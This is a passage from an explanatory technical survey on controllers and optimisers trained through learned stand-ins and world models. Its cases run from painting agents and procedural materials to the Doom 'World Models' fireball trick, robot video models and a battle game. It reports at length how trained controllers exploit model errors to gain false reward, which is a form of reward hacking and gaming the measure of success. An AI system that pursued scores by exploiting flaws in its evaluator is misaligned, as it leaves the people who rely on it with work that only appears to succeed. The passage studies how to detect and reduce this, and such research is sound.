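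The training data also limited which patterns the stand-in could draw. Random settings often produced "bricks" that did not resemble bricks and other absurd patterns, so Hu and colleagues sampled settings from the ranges that artists had used in a library of more than 7,000 materials. They made 300,000 images for each generator this way. When a target needed more bricks than those ranges allowed, the stand-in could not draw it.

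Their optimisation has three stages:

1. Keep the generator fixed and adjust only the filters, to get the colour and roughness approximately right.
2. Put the stand-in in place of the generator, try 500 random groups of settings, and start from the one that looks most like the target. Then adjust the generator's settings and the filters together by gradient descent.
3. Put the real generator back with the settings from stage 2, hold those settings fixed, and adjust the filters again in smaller steps.

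The third stage exists because the stand-in's images may differ slightly from the real generator's. In one example, the optimiser turns a leather material into scratched potato skin, and the paper shows the result before the swap, after it and after the final adjustment. Hu and colleagues say that the swap can introduce small errors, but they don't report the loss just before and just after it. Comparing those two values would have measured the transfer gap directly.

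Averaged over all the materials, the method's loss based on image features was 0.408, compared with 0.548 for MATch, and its loss based on texture statistics was 0.261, compared with 1.038. The procedure ends with the real generator in place, so these are presumably true losses, and they are good evidence that the method as a whole worked. They do not isolate the stand-in's error, because stage 3 may have hidden some of it. The filters can compensate for a pattern that is slightly too pale, but they cannot correct the number of bricks the generator draws.

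Li, Shi and Matusik (2023), in *End-to-End Procedural Material Capture with Proxy-Free Mixed-Integer Optimization*, re-examined the published results and report that exporting the optimised settings to the real software, Adobe Substance 3D Designer, introduced further errors. Some surfaces had false bumps, and in one material the map of surface angles no longer lined up with the map of colours. They also found wrong whole-number settings and a brick wall with the wrong number of rows and columns. The paper presents a rival method without neural stand-ins, and its comparison consists of selected pictures. The errors are real, but random settings might have produced similar ones, so the pictures do not establish that the optimiser favoured settings that produce them.

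### Where transfer was reported to work

Zheng, Jiang and Huang (2019) reported in *StrokeNet* that their agent could transfer its skills directly to real software. They wrote a painting program that runs in a web browser and trained a stand-in for it. Each stroke has a colour, a brush radius and 16 points, each with two coordinates and a pressure, for a total of 52 numbers. To get smooth but unpredictable curves for the training data, they simulated three bodies moving under one another's gravity and used the paths as strokes, which gave them about 600,000 images. They then froze the stand-in and trained the agent to copy digits, characters and simple drawings.

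Zheng and colleagues tested transfer by printing the target, the stand-in's picture and the browser program's picture side by side, much as Nakano did. They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits and applied it to the agent's copies. It recognised 90.82% of the original test images, 88.43% of copies drawn in three steps and 79.33% of copies drawn in one. They do not specify whether the stand-in or the browser program drew the copies. In either case, the classifier measures whether a digit is legible, which lines of the wrong thickness usually don't affect.

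The agent's loss also penalised the distance between neighbouring points in a stroke. Without this penalty, the agent failed to learn the right order for the points. Zheng and colleagues explain that their stand-in was very likely to draw the wrong picture when the points were far apart. The good transfer therefore depended partly on keeping the agent away from strokes that the stand-in tended to draw badly.

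*Face-to-Parameter Translation for Game Character Auto-Creation* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns a player's photograph into a game character. The character editor of the game *Justice* has 264 settings for male faces and 310 for female ones. Of these, 208 are continuous, such as the width of an eyebrow, and the rest select options such as hairstyles, beards and lipstick. Shi and colleagues generated 20,000 random faces with the game engine, used 80% to train a stand-in and kept the rest for validation. For each photograph, they adjusted the settings through the stand-in for up to 50 steps. They calculated the loss with a face recognition network and a network that locates features such as the eyes and mouth.

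The discrete settings could have caused the same trouble as Nakano's brush sizes, because the engine cannot draw a mixture of two hairstyles. Shi and colleagues gave each style a score and converted the scores into weights with a softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e^(βx) for a score x, with β set to 100. If two styles score 0.6 and 0.5, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the stand-in receives almost a single style. Mixtures are still possible when the scores are nearly equal. Scores of 0.505 and 0.495 give weights of about 73% and 27%.

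To check the stand-in, Shi and colleagues compared its pictures with the engine's for three faces they had set up by hand, and found them very similar, even in the hair. They tested the whole system on 50 photographs of celebrities. Fifteen volunteers chose the version with both parts of the loss 50.26% of the time, and the versions with only one part 36.27% and 13.47% of the time. The system went into a commercial game in October 2018, and players used it more than a million times.

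Given this record, the real faces were probably not badly wrong in most cases. There could still have been a moderate transfer gap, because the volunteers did not compare the stand-in's faces with the engine's, and players could correct a face by hand afterwards. The three hand-made faces show how well the stand-in draws sensible settings, but an optimiser may find different kinds of settings. Even so, exploitation may well have been weak here, since each search was short and started from an average face.

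### Telling an exploit from a poor fit

A controller exploits a stand-in's error when it chooses an action because of that error. In terms of the earlier decomposition of the loss, the errors at the chosen actions then point towards the target more than the errors at comparable actions do. A stand-in can also be wrong about the controller's actions without being exploited. For example, if an autoencoder smudges every large brushstroke, a painting with large strokes will look different in MyPaint from the autoencoder's version, even if a person planned it.

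One way to tell an exploit from a poor fit is to compare the transfer gap of the controller's strokes with that of strokes that no optimiser selected, such as a person's attempt at the same target. A poor fit should affect both to a similar degree. Changing the target also helps, because a smudge appears whatever the agent is painting, while an exploit should appear mainly where it lowers the stand-in loss. If the stand-in loss keeps falling during training while the true loss levels off or rises, the later gains are probably coming from the errors.

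Nakano's thick digits fit the description of an exploit well, even without such measurements. The agent could have used strokes that the stand-in drew accurately, but it used odd ones, on digits that no real brush was thick enough to draw. The in-between brush widths also count as exploits, since the agent reached them by following slopes that MyPaint does not have. They are a milder case because the real program may not have been able to produce anything better.

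The results on materials are more mixed. The autoencoder's patterns resemble an exploit because they gave a good match that the real generator could not reproduce, though there was no true loss to compare. The ordinary StyleGAN2 matched poorly even in its own pictures, so it showed no false success. When a brick wall had too many bricks for the stand-in, the error made the right answer look worse than it was, so an optimiser would tend to avoid that answer rather than be drawn to a wrong one.

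Some failures come from the loss rather than the stand-in. In one result from Hu and colleagues, the target has seven by seven tiles, but the optimised material has six by seven. They attribute this to their loss, which compares overall appearance rather than individual pixels. An optimiser using the same loss with the real generator could have made the same mistake.

### Stand-ins for renderers in 2025 and 2026

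Approximation error is still a concern in recent work, although reports as clear as Nakano's report of thick digits are hard to find. In a doctoral thesis on procedural materials, Li (2025) identifies the lack of an "approximation-free" way to refine a graph's settings as one limit on the visual quality of current methods.

*Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (Ardelean, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) does not use a stand-in for the renderer. Instead, it trains a network to take an image and propose several settings that might have produced it. The real renderer draws these candidates, and an evolutionary search keeps and varies the best. The network can propose bad settings, but they score badly when the real renderer draws them. Michael Fischer had earlier worked on ZeroGrads, which does use a neural stand-in.

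The best recent evidence on transfer comes from the stand-in for film lighting by Sancho and colleagues. They optimised the position, size and colour of lights through the network to match a target image, then drew the resulting scene with Mitsuba, a conventional physically based renderer. With one light, they report that the peak signal-to-noise ratio against the target rose from 14.3 to 39.5 decibels, averaged over three scenes. Every 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error, so the squared error fell roughly 330-fold. This is an improvement in the true loss because Mitsuba drew the images.

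The result was 29.6 decibels with three lights and 32.4 with twenty. Errors in the stand-in could explain some of the shortfall, but so could an optimiser that gets stuck. When each step used a random 0.1% of the pixels, the result for three lights rose to 31.3 decibels with the same stand-in. This suggests that the search was part of the difficulty, though the evidence is weak because each configuration had only five runs. Sancho and colleagues do not list the stand-in's own score for the same lights alongside these figures, so the transfer gap is again unknown.

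Exploitation should be weak in the problem Sancho and colleagues studied, because a spherical light has only four numbers for its position and radius, and the network trained on a continually changing set of random lights. The network's accuracy still depends on where those lights were. The training data contained few useful samples from inside a lampshade, and when the researchers put a light there, the network lit the scene wrongly because it mishandled how the shade blocks light. They chose that position to illustrate the limitation, but an optimiser could also move a light there if the false illumination happened to match the target.

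## Controllers trained inside learned game worlds

A learned world model predicts the next state of a game, or of a robot's surroundings, from the current state and an action. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, so errors can carry forward from step to step. In Nakano's system, by contrast, an error in one brushstroke does not change how the stand-in draws the next. In the best-known case of exploitation, from 2018, a controller trained inside a model of the video game Doom learned to make the monsters' fireballs disappear. In 2026, robotics researchers reported similar false successes, along with many controllers that also worked on real robots.

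### How errors accumulate

Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most ε at each step, and the real environment multiplies any difference between two states by at most L per step. After one step, the error is at most ε. During the second step, that error can grow to Lε, and the model can add another ε. After T steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this comes to about 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1 and 11.6 if L is 1.1. Errors fade in a system that settles by itself, such as a marble in a bowl, and grow in one where a small difference can change the outcome, such as whether a fireball hits or misses.

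The calculation assumes that ε stays constant, which is optimistic. The model was trained on real states, but after a few steps it is predicting from its own slightly wrong output, so its next prediction may be worse. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how error grows in a video model of a robot arm, using a standard measure of how different two images look. The distance between predicted and real frames was 0.047 for sequences of 128 frames, 0.063 for 256 and 0.091 for 512. Their model always received the true first frame as a reference. In a separate test on one group of tasks, removing this reference raised the distance at 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133.

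Those errors arose on recorded sequences, without a controller trying to exploit the model. A controller also determines which states come up. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed model fails most often on the states that a changed controller visits. Limiting the controller to a few actions offers little protection. With three choices per step, there are about 7 × 10²³ different sequences of 50 steps, so random play covers almost none of them. A controller can combine ordinary moves into a sequence that leads to states missing from the model's data.

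### The Doom experiment

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a Doom scenario called Take Cover. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

Their system had three parts:

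- The encoder was a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that smoothed Nakano's brushstrokes. It compressed each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 64 numbers.
- The predictor was a recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps. From the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory, it predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Instead of a single prediction, it gave probabilities for a range of possible next frames.
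- The controller was a single weighted sum with 1,088 weights. The sum gave a number between −1 and 1, and the system divided that range into thirds for left, stay and right.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. They fitted the encoder to the frames and then the predictor to the encoded sequences. The predictor then replaced the real game, which they never used to train a controller. It produced each new state in encoded form, without drawing any pictures, and ended the game when the predicted probability of death passed 50%.

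They trained the controller with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It randomly generates 64 sets of weights around its current best guess, runs each set through 16 games, and averages the scores. It then moves the guess towards the sets that scored best, adjusts the spread of the next 64 to favour directions that have worked, and repeats. This method needs only the final scores, so no gradient passed through the predictor. The exploit that followed therefore came from repeated selection, whereas gradients guided Nakano's agent.

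### The vanishing fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting a single fireball during some games. It could also move in a way that put out fireballs as they began to form. Movement has neither effect in the real game. The predictor had learned which events usually follow others in the recordings, and some sequences of movements led it to predict a room without fireballs. Dharna and colleagues retell the case as an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

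The predictor was inaccurate in other ways too, such as failing to keep track of the number of monsters. Its training data came from random play, which survives about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained few long games, whereas a controller that never encountered a fireball would play on to step 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their controller had more information than a human player, who sees only the screen. Of its 1,088 inputs, 64 described the current frame and the other 1,024 came from the predictor's internal memory. That memory determines what happens next in the learned world, so reading it is like reading the memory of a game engine. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that this access let the controller search efficiently for ways to manipulate the memory. The controller could alter the memory only through its moves, but it could time those moves by the memory's exact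 contents.

The predictor still runs alongside the real game and supplies its memory to the controller, but that memory no longer determines whether a monster shoots, so a trick that depends on it stops working.

The predictor's memory can also help a controller play the real game. In a car-racing task, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in the real game and used the encoder and predictor only to describe the scene. The controller scored 906 with the predictor's memory and 632 without it. They did not report the same comparison for Doom, so it is unknown how much access to the memory contributed to the fireball trick.

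### Making the learned world more random

To remedy this, they made the learned world less predictable. The predictor describes the next state as a mixture of five bell curves, each with a weight. To produce a state, it picks one curve with a probability equal to its weight, then draws a value from that curve. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes this draw. It raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to one. It also widens the curves when τ is high and narrows them when τ is low.

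In a simplified example, one curve stands for "a monster shoots", with a weight of 10%, and another for "nothing happens", with a weight of 90%. At a temperature of 1, the monster shoots 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 1.2%, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces it to about one in 3.5 billion. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increases it to 13%, and raising it to 1.3 increases it to 16%.

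Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show the spread between games. Higher scores are better, unlike losses, so the transfer gap here is the score in the learned world minus the score in the real game.

| Temperature | Learned world | Real game | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
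| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the learned world but did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random, but the difference of 17 steps is small given the spread of scores.

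This failure differs from the fireball trick because the model was wrong for every way of playing, so the controller did not have to find an error. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters did not shoot, no matter what the controller did, because the predictor almost never switched to the curves in which fireballs form. Nearly every set of weights would then get about the same score, so the evolutionary method would have no basis for choosing among them. In the terms used for painting agents, this is closer to a poor fit than to an exploit, although it produced the largest gap in the table.

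Raising the temperature restores the fireballs, so the controller has something to learn from, and it also makes exploits less reliable. A sequence of moves that puts out a fireball works only if the predictor responds in a particular way at each step, and random draws often prevent that. Dodging works against many different fireballs, so the randomness affects it less.

Too much randomness harms training in another way. Fireballs move less predictably, and the controller sometimes dies through bad luck whatever it does, so skill makes less difference to the score. Ha and Schmidhuber found that if the temperature was too high, the world was too difficult for the agent to learn anything. The table shows only the start of this decline. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller still averaged 753 in the real game, far better than random play, and its scores varied less than at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber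 describe its strategy as less risky.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, presents temperature as the way to overcome exploitation. The evidence for a large effect is strong, since the real score rose more than fivefold between 0.5 and 1.15, but the best setting is less certain because the table has only one result per temperature. Raising the temperature makes the learned world harder than the real one, which is why the controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in training. It does not correct the predictor's errors, such as the wrong number of monsters.

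Finding the right temperature also required testing in the real game. Scores in the learned world fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a researcher with only those scores would have picked 0.1.

### Short plans and frequent corrections

A learned model does less harm if the controller uses it for only a few steps at a time. In model predictive control, the controller plans a short sequence of actions in the model, carries out only the first action in the real environment, observes the result and plans again. Each observation replaces the predicted state with the true one, so errors accumulate only within a single plan.

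In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested whether their planning method exploits errors in its learned model. The method takes five candidate plans from an already trained controller and improves each with one gradient step through the model. They tested a version that plans 15 steps ahead from camera images. The task, Acrobot Swingup, is to swing a two-link pendulum upright with a motor at the joint between the links.

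Spieler and Behnke compared the model's predicted total reward with the reward the controller actually received, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They found quite small differences and concluded that the controller may not have been exploiting the model. They suggested that the planning horizon was short enough and that replanning at every step helped correct errors.

Their method also searches very little, evaluating the model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 times for two of the methods they tested against. Such a short search should by itself limit exploitation of the model's errors.

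The result is limited because it covers one task, on which the controller averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points. The model's predictions matched reality closely at that level, but they might not for the much better plans that a stronger search might look for.

Longer plans also make the gradients less reliable. The gradient of the final reward with respect to the first action is a product of the model's gradients at every step in between, so their errors compound. Spieler and Behnke found that on a simple pendulum, longer plans made gradients from the learned model vary much more from run to run, but those from the true simulator only moderately more.

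A short plan cannot cover the whole task, so planners of this kind usually add a second network to estimate the value of what happens after the plan ends. That estimate can also be wrong. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, Spieler and Behnke found that the value network of TD-MPC2, an established planning method, overestimated early in training and underestimated at the end. The safe length of a plan therefore depends on the errors of both networks.

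### Robots trained inside video models

More recent world models generate the next video frames from the current camera images and an action. A separate network usually judges from those frames whether the task has succeeded. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that learned Minecraft by reinforcement learning entirely inside such a model. The harder the milestone, the more this training improved on imitating human players.

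Robots are a harder test because success often depends on a small area where the gripper touches an object. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe objects that snap into the gripper before it makes contact. They add that if a model shows an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, the controller may start to carry an object it does not hold. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's controller from scratch in a video model, without human demonstrations. One exploit was to pull a box towards the hand by an invisible force. In each of seven rounds, the researchers ran such exploits on the real robot to collect data and then refitted the model.

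Many of these errors come from training data that contains mostly successful attempts. A model that has seen few missed grasps tends to predict that a grasp will succeed. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on six hours of human demonstrations with one trained on six hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised. On successful grasps, the two were about equally accurate, with image distances of 0.084 and 0.082 (lower is better). On missed grasps, the model trained on play was clearly better, at 0.066 compared with 0.080. The paper also reports that some controllers trained for comparison improved inside the model but did worse on the real robot, because they exploited false predictions.

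Liu and colleagues measured how much a video model can overestimate a controller's success rate. The controller's task was to put a bowl on a plate, and a conventional physics simulator served as the real environment. From 25 familiar starting positions, the controller succeeded 68% of the time in the simulator and 60% in the video model. When the researchers moved the bowl several centimetres, outside the range of the model's training data, the controller failed all 25 attempts in the simulator but succeeded in 36% of attempts in the model. Because the controller had not been trained in the model, these false successes reflect the model's poor fit and not an exploit. They show how much false reward is available to a controller that does train there.

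Jiang and colleagues fitted a video model to 1,500 attempts by a starting controller, then improved the controller inside the model. As training went on, success in the model could keep rising while success in the real environment, here also a physics simulator, lagged behind. They then refitted the model to 1,000 attempts by the improved controller, and the gap narrowed. Exploitation should produce this pattern, but an increasingly poor fit could produce it too.

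The same experiments gave further evidence that the controller had moved away from the model's training data. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the starting controller raised average success on two groups of tasks only from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 attempts by the improved controller raised it to 82.5%.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that their controller was not mainly learning to exploit the model's errors. During training, they recorded the controller's actions inside the model and replayed them in the simulator from the same starting state. They then scored how well the model's predictions of success or failure matched the simulator's results, giving successes and failures equal weight. In their uncorrected model, this agreement rose from 63% at the start of training to 80% after 50 rounds. It should have fallen if the controller had mainly been learning to exploit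 errors. The controller could still have exploited some errors, because the score does not separate false successes from false failures.

The controllers also learned useful behavior despite the models' errors. On a real two-armed robot, training in a video model raised average success over four tasks from 31% to 39%. Success reached 51% when the training used a model that Liu and colleagues had corrected by comparing its predictions with recordings of real attempts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, training in the model raised success from 51% to 80% on one real robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise arm. A policy trained only inside a model of a ten-hero battle game won 70.2% of its real games on one side of the map, according to *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026).

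*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares seven learned models with a conventional simulator on two robot tasks. Controllers trained in any of the seven beat the starting controller, but none matched a controller trained in the simulator. On a bottle-adjustment task, the starting controller succeeded 55% of the time, and training in the simulator raised this to 79%. Training in two of the learned models with one type of reward raised it to 63% and 71%. Exploitation may explain part of this shortfall, but a model that predicts contact imprecisely would also produce a weaker controller, even without exploitation.

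Conventional simulators can have the same problem. In *WEVO* (2026), reinforcement learning in a simulator lowered a robot's real-world success rate on all three tasks. The researchers consider this consistent with the controller exploiting visual differences between the simulator and the real world. Training in a video model fitted to the robot's own attempts raised the real-world success rate, and success in the model rose with it.

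A close match between model and reality is weaker evidence when it is measured before training. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a video model and on a real robot, across six combinations of task and controller, each tested 120 times in each setting. The researchers measured this before any reinforcement learning in the model, so no controller could yet have learned to exploit its errors.

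## Why the error does not show during training

A researcher who trains a painting agent through a stand-in usually watches the loss curve and a preview of the current painting. They may also have an accuracy score for the stand-in from before the agent's training. All of these can look good while the agent exploits the stand-in's errors.

### The loss and the preview both come from the stand-in

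The loss curve plots the stand-in loss S, which is the true loss T plus the error E. If S falls from 1.0 to 0.6, T may have fallen by 0.4 while E stayed the same. But T may instead have risen from 1.0 to 1.1 while E fell from 0 to −0.5, and the curve would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires running the real renderer, which the stand-in is meant to avoid.

The usual test for overfitting, which checks whether the loss is also low on examples kept out of training, does not reveal the error either. For a painting agent, these examples would be digits it has never copied. If the stand-in also draws the test paintings, an agent that has learned to make thick lines from short, curved strokes can do the same on new digits, and the test loss will be as low as the training loss.

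A preview rendered by the stand-in cannot show an error that the loss misses, because both depend on the same picture, C(a). An exploit makes the preview look better. A person comparing previews with targets would have approved Nakano's thick digits, which looked wrong only when rendered in MyPaint.

A video model's errors can be harder to spot because its pictures are convincing. Jiang and colleagues show frames of a robot's grasp succeeding in the model beside frames of the same attempt failing in reality. Liu and colleagues measured how little a video's appearance reveals about its accuracy. They gave each model recorded action sequences, some successful and some not, and had a separate network score the predicted videos for success. They calculated how often a successful sequence scored higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

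The basic model scored 0.712 on this test. Further training with Self Forcing, an existing method that makes the model's videos look more like another model's, made the images much more realistic. A standard distance between generated and real images fell from 20.2 to 10.5, but the ranking score did not improve and was 0.699 afterwards.

### Validation on random strokes

Before using a stand-in, researchers normally check its accuracy on actions that were not in its training data. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Neural Painting*, did this for networks that imitate oil paint, watercolour, marker pens and coloured tape. They adjusted the strokes of each picture directly, by gradient descent through the network, without a painting agent.

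The accuracy measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), as in the film-lighting tests. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀(mean squared error). On randomly generated strokes, the mean PSNR was 26.98 decibels for oil paint and 31.39 for watercolour, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 0.045 and 0.027 per pixel.

Testing network designs on the same kind of random strokes is a fair way to find which one imitates such strokes best. Zou and colleagues' network has one part that draws the stroke's outline and another that draws its colour. Removing either part lowered the PSNR for both brushes, and the full network scored about 2.5 to 5 decibels higher than earlier designs.

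The PSNR is measured on random strokes, which may differ from the strokes that gradient descent later chooses. Suppose the network's squared error is 100 times larger than usual on one random stroke in 10,000. The PSNR for that stroke is 20 decibels lower, which reduces the mean over all strokes by only 0.002 decibels. If such strokes lower the optimiser's loss, it can fill a whole painting with them.

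More random training data closes this gap slowly. Zou and colleagues generated 3.2 million new strokes in each of 400 rounds of training, or 1.28 billion in total. An oil-paint stroke has eleven adjustable numbers, and the chance that any of those strokes had all eleven in the top tenth of their range is only about 1%.

Zou and colleagues also plot the loss as a painting proceeds, but they define it on the network's canvas and do not report it for the same strokes in the original graphics engine. Neither the PSNR nor the loss curve can confirm that the paintings transferred accurately, though they may well have.

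In other kinds of design, a stand-in's errors on random candidates can be a poor guide to its errors on the candidates it rates highest. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studied three tasks in which the true value of every candidate was known. In one, which was to choose among 576 settings of a classifier, two linear stand-ins fitted by the same recipe overestimated random candidates by more than a set tolerance at almost the same rate, 24.7% and 25.2%. When each stand-in picked the candidate it rated highest from groups of 1,000, the first never overestimated its pick by more than the tolerance, and the second always did.

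A search picks the candidate that the stand-in rates highest, so an overestimate affects the result only if it puts a candidate at the top. In the worst case, the stand-in rates every overestimated candidate above all the others. If a fraction p of candidates is overestimated, a search over N random candidates then picks one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 0.1% and N at 1,000, this is 63%.

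A random check can therefore also be too pessimistic. Some of Ma and Zhao's stand-ins overestimated up to a third of random candidates, yet their failure rate fell to zero as the groups grew. Across 432 fitted models, R², a common accuracy score, predicted the quality of the chosen candidate moderately well on two tasks, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. On the third task, choosing a neural network's architecture, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.38.

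Two engineering studies found similar problems at the designs that optimisers preferred. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), which concerns electronic power modules, the predictions of stress in a ceramic part were furthest too low at the designs with the lowest predicted stress, by about a quarter in the first round. These designs lay at the edges of the permitted range. Some of this error may come from the simulation, because its stress values changed by up to 16% at some designs when the researchers changed its grid.

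*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. Its stand-in was trained only on simulations that finished properly, and it often predicted high scores for wings whose simulations failed. The researchers trained classifiers to flag such wings in advance. On held-out original data, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. On wings optimisers proposed, they scored from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to 0.75.

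### Errors that disappear in an average

A score can also be good despite an error on the strokes it tests, because it averages over pixels. Suppose the real renderer draws a black line 60 pixels long on a white canvas of 128 by 128, and the stand-in adds a row of mid-grey pixels along one edge. Those 60 pixels are each wrong by 0.5, so the total squared error is 15. Averaged over all 16,384 pixels, this gives a PSNR of 30.4 decibels, which is better than the average for Zou and colleagues' oil paint.

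If the target has black pixels in that extra row, the true loss is 60, because the real line leaves those 60 pixels white. The stand-in loss is 60 × 0.5² = 15, a quarter of the true loss. Random speckle of 0.03 on every pixel would have had the same PSNR but raised the stand-in loss to about 75. The grey edge is more dangerous because it always makes lines thicker, so a controller can use it whenever a target calls for a thicker line.

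Liu and colleagues note that the usual training loss for robot videos gives the small contact area around the gripper no more weight than the background. When they continued training on pixels alone, the pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at ranking successful sequences above failed ones. Such models also overestimated success most for the weakest controllers, which made weak and strong controllers look more alike than they were.

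The same problem can occur even when the test data come from the controller's own behaviour. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, took a learned model of a pole balanced on a cart and altered it to make the controller perform badly. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the model's adjustable numbers, and penalised any loss of accuracy on data from the controller's own runs. The controller's reward in the real task fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy score improved slightly. The result shows that a model with good average accuracy can still make a small error at a critical moment. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because Lambert and colleagues had to search for this one.

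### A battle game with an outside judge

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* contains the most detailed record of unnoticed exploitation. Jordy Kieto trained a controller for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. Each team tries to destroy the other's base, which is protected by towers, while smaller computer-controlled fighters advance along three lanes. The two sides of the map are called radiant and dire, and a game lasts up to 6,000 time steps, or ticks. The controller directs all five heroes on one side, and a neural network supplied with the game directs the other five.

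The learned model represents each of the game's 206 units by its position, health and other properties, and predicts how these change from tick to tick, without drawing images. Hand-written rules add new fighters, but the model has to learn movement, fighting, deaths and the fall of towers. Kieto trained the controller in stretches of 1,400 ticks without correcting the model from the real game. Comparable systems typically predict 15 to 20 steps at a time.

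The real game never supplied a gradient, but after every update Kieto had the controller play 60 real games on each side. In those games, the controller repeatedly improved and then collapsed. In two runs whose learning rates differed sixfold, it would rise to about 30 wins in 60 games as radiant, then fall to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The two runs needed nine resets in total.

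Kieto compared the real wins during the collapse of the slower run with several other measurements:

| Measurement | Where it was taken | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned model | 0.23 |
| Experience points | Learned model | 0.29 |
| Hero deaths | Learned model | 0.16 |
| Own towers | Learned model | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the controller's choices | During training | −0.37 |
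| Kills | Real game | 0.84 |
| Hero deaths | Real game | 0.82 |

Real kills and deaths fell along with real wins, and games ran to the time limit. Kieto concludes that the controller was learning to stop fighting. The reward included a penalty for dying, and the learned model gave too many experience points for safe play, so avoiding fights scored well in the model. In the real game, avoiding fights meant the controller no longer won before time ran out.

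Sampling noise probably does not explain the difference between the two groups of correlations. Chance alone would typically move a result of 30 wins in 60 by about four, far less than the drops Kieto recorded, and every row of the table used the same win counts. However, there were few measurements inside the learned model, and others might have revealed the problem. Spieler and Behnke, whose model predicted rewards accurately on the one task they checked, suggest using several models to account for uncertainty. Disagreement between such models might have warned of the problem here.

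### Where the learned model was wrong

Kieto built a replay tool to locate the errors. It starts the real game and the learned model from the same state and gives both the same recorded actions for all ten heroes. After a short warm-up, the model continues from its own predictions alone. Because the actions are identical, any difference between the two comes from the model, not the controller's choices.

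A user can move through the replay tick by tick, find where the versions start to diverge, and compare any unit's properties side by side. The tool also marks events such as deaths and falling towers. In one 300-tick replay, the model predicted 269 uses of special abilities, while the real game had 95. The tool can also run over hundreds of recorded games to collect statistics on such differences.

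The original model predicted tower falls at about the right rate on the data used to fit it, and 71% of the falls it predicted really happened. Kieto then tested it on 100 real games that the final controller had played and none of the models had seen. In those games, the model predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls, and only 29% of the falls it predicted really happened. Since destroying towers earns reward, Kieto describes the model as wrong in the controller's favour.

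The next table gives the errors after 200 ticks, with a simple rule for comparison: predict that nothing changes.

| Model | Hero position (map cells) | Hero health | Tower health | Predicted tower falls ÷ real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 127.5 | 87.0 | 1.79 |
| After a first round of retraining | 13.6 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 1.27 |
| After continuous retraining | 9.7 | 69.4 | 42.7 | 1.16 |
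| "Nothing changes" | 28.5 | 104.9 | 48.8 | – |

The original model predicted the health of heroes and towers less accurately than assuming no change. These games came from the final controller, not from the controllers that collapsed, so part of the error may come from a poor fit to unfamiliar play. Still, the figures show that the model's good results on its own data were a poor guide to its accuracy on the games this controller played.

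### Retraining the model and anchoring the controller

Kieto used two remedies together. The first was to keep retraining the learned model while the controller trained, with a quarter of each batch drawn from the controller's 100 most recent real games. The second was to add a penalty to the training loss that grew as the controller's action probabilities moved away from those of an anchor, the version of the controller with the best record in real games so far. Kieto also removed the penalty for dying.

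Separate tests of the controller's training suggest that adding an anchor mattered most for stability. Removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while the anchor prevented it. Kieto ran each test only once. With both changes and continuous retraining, the controller needed no resets in 69 updates.

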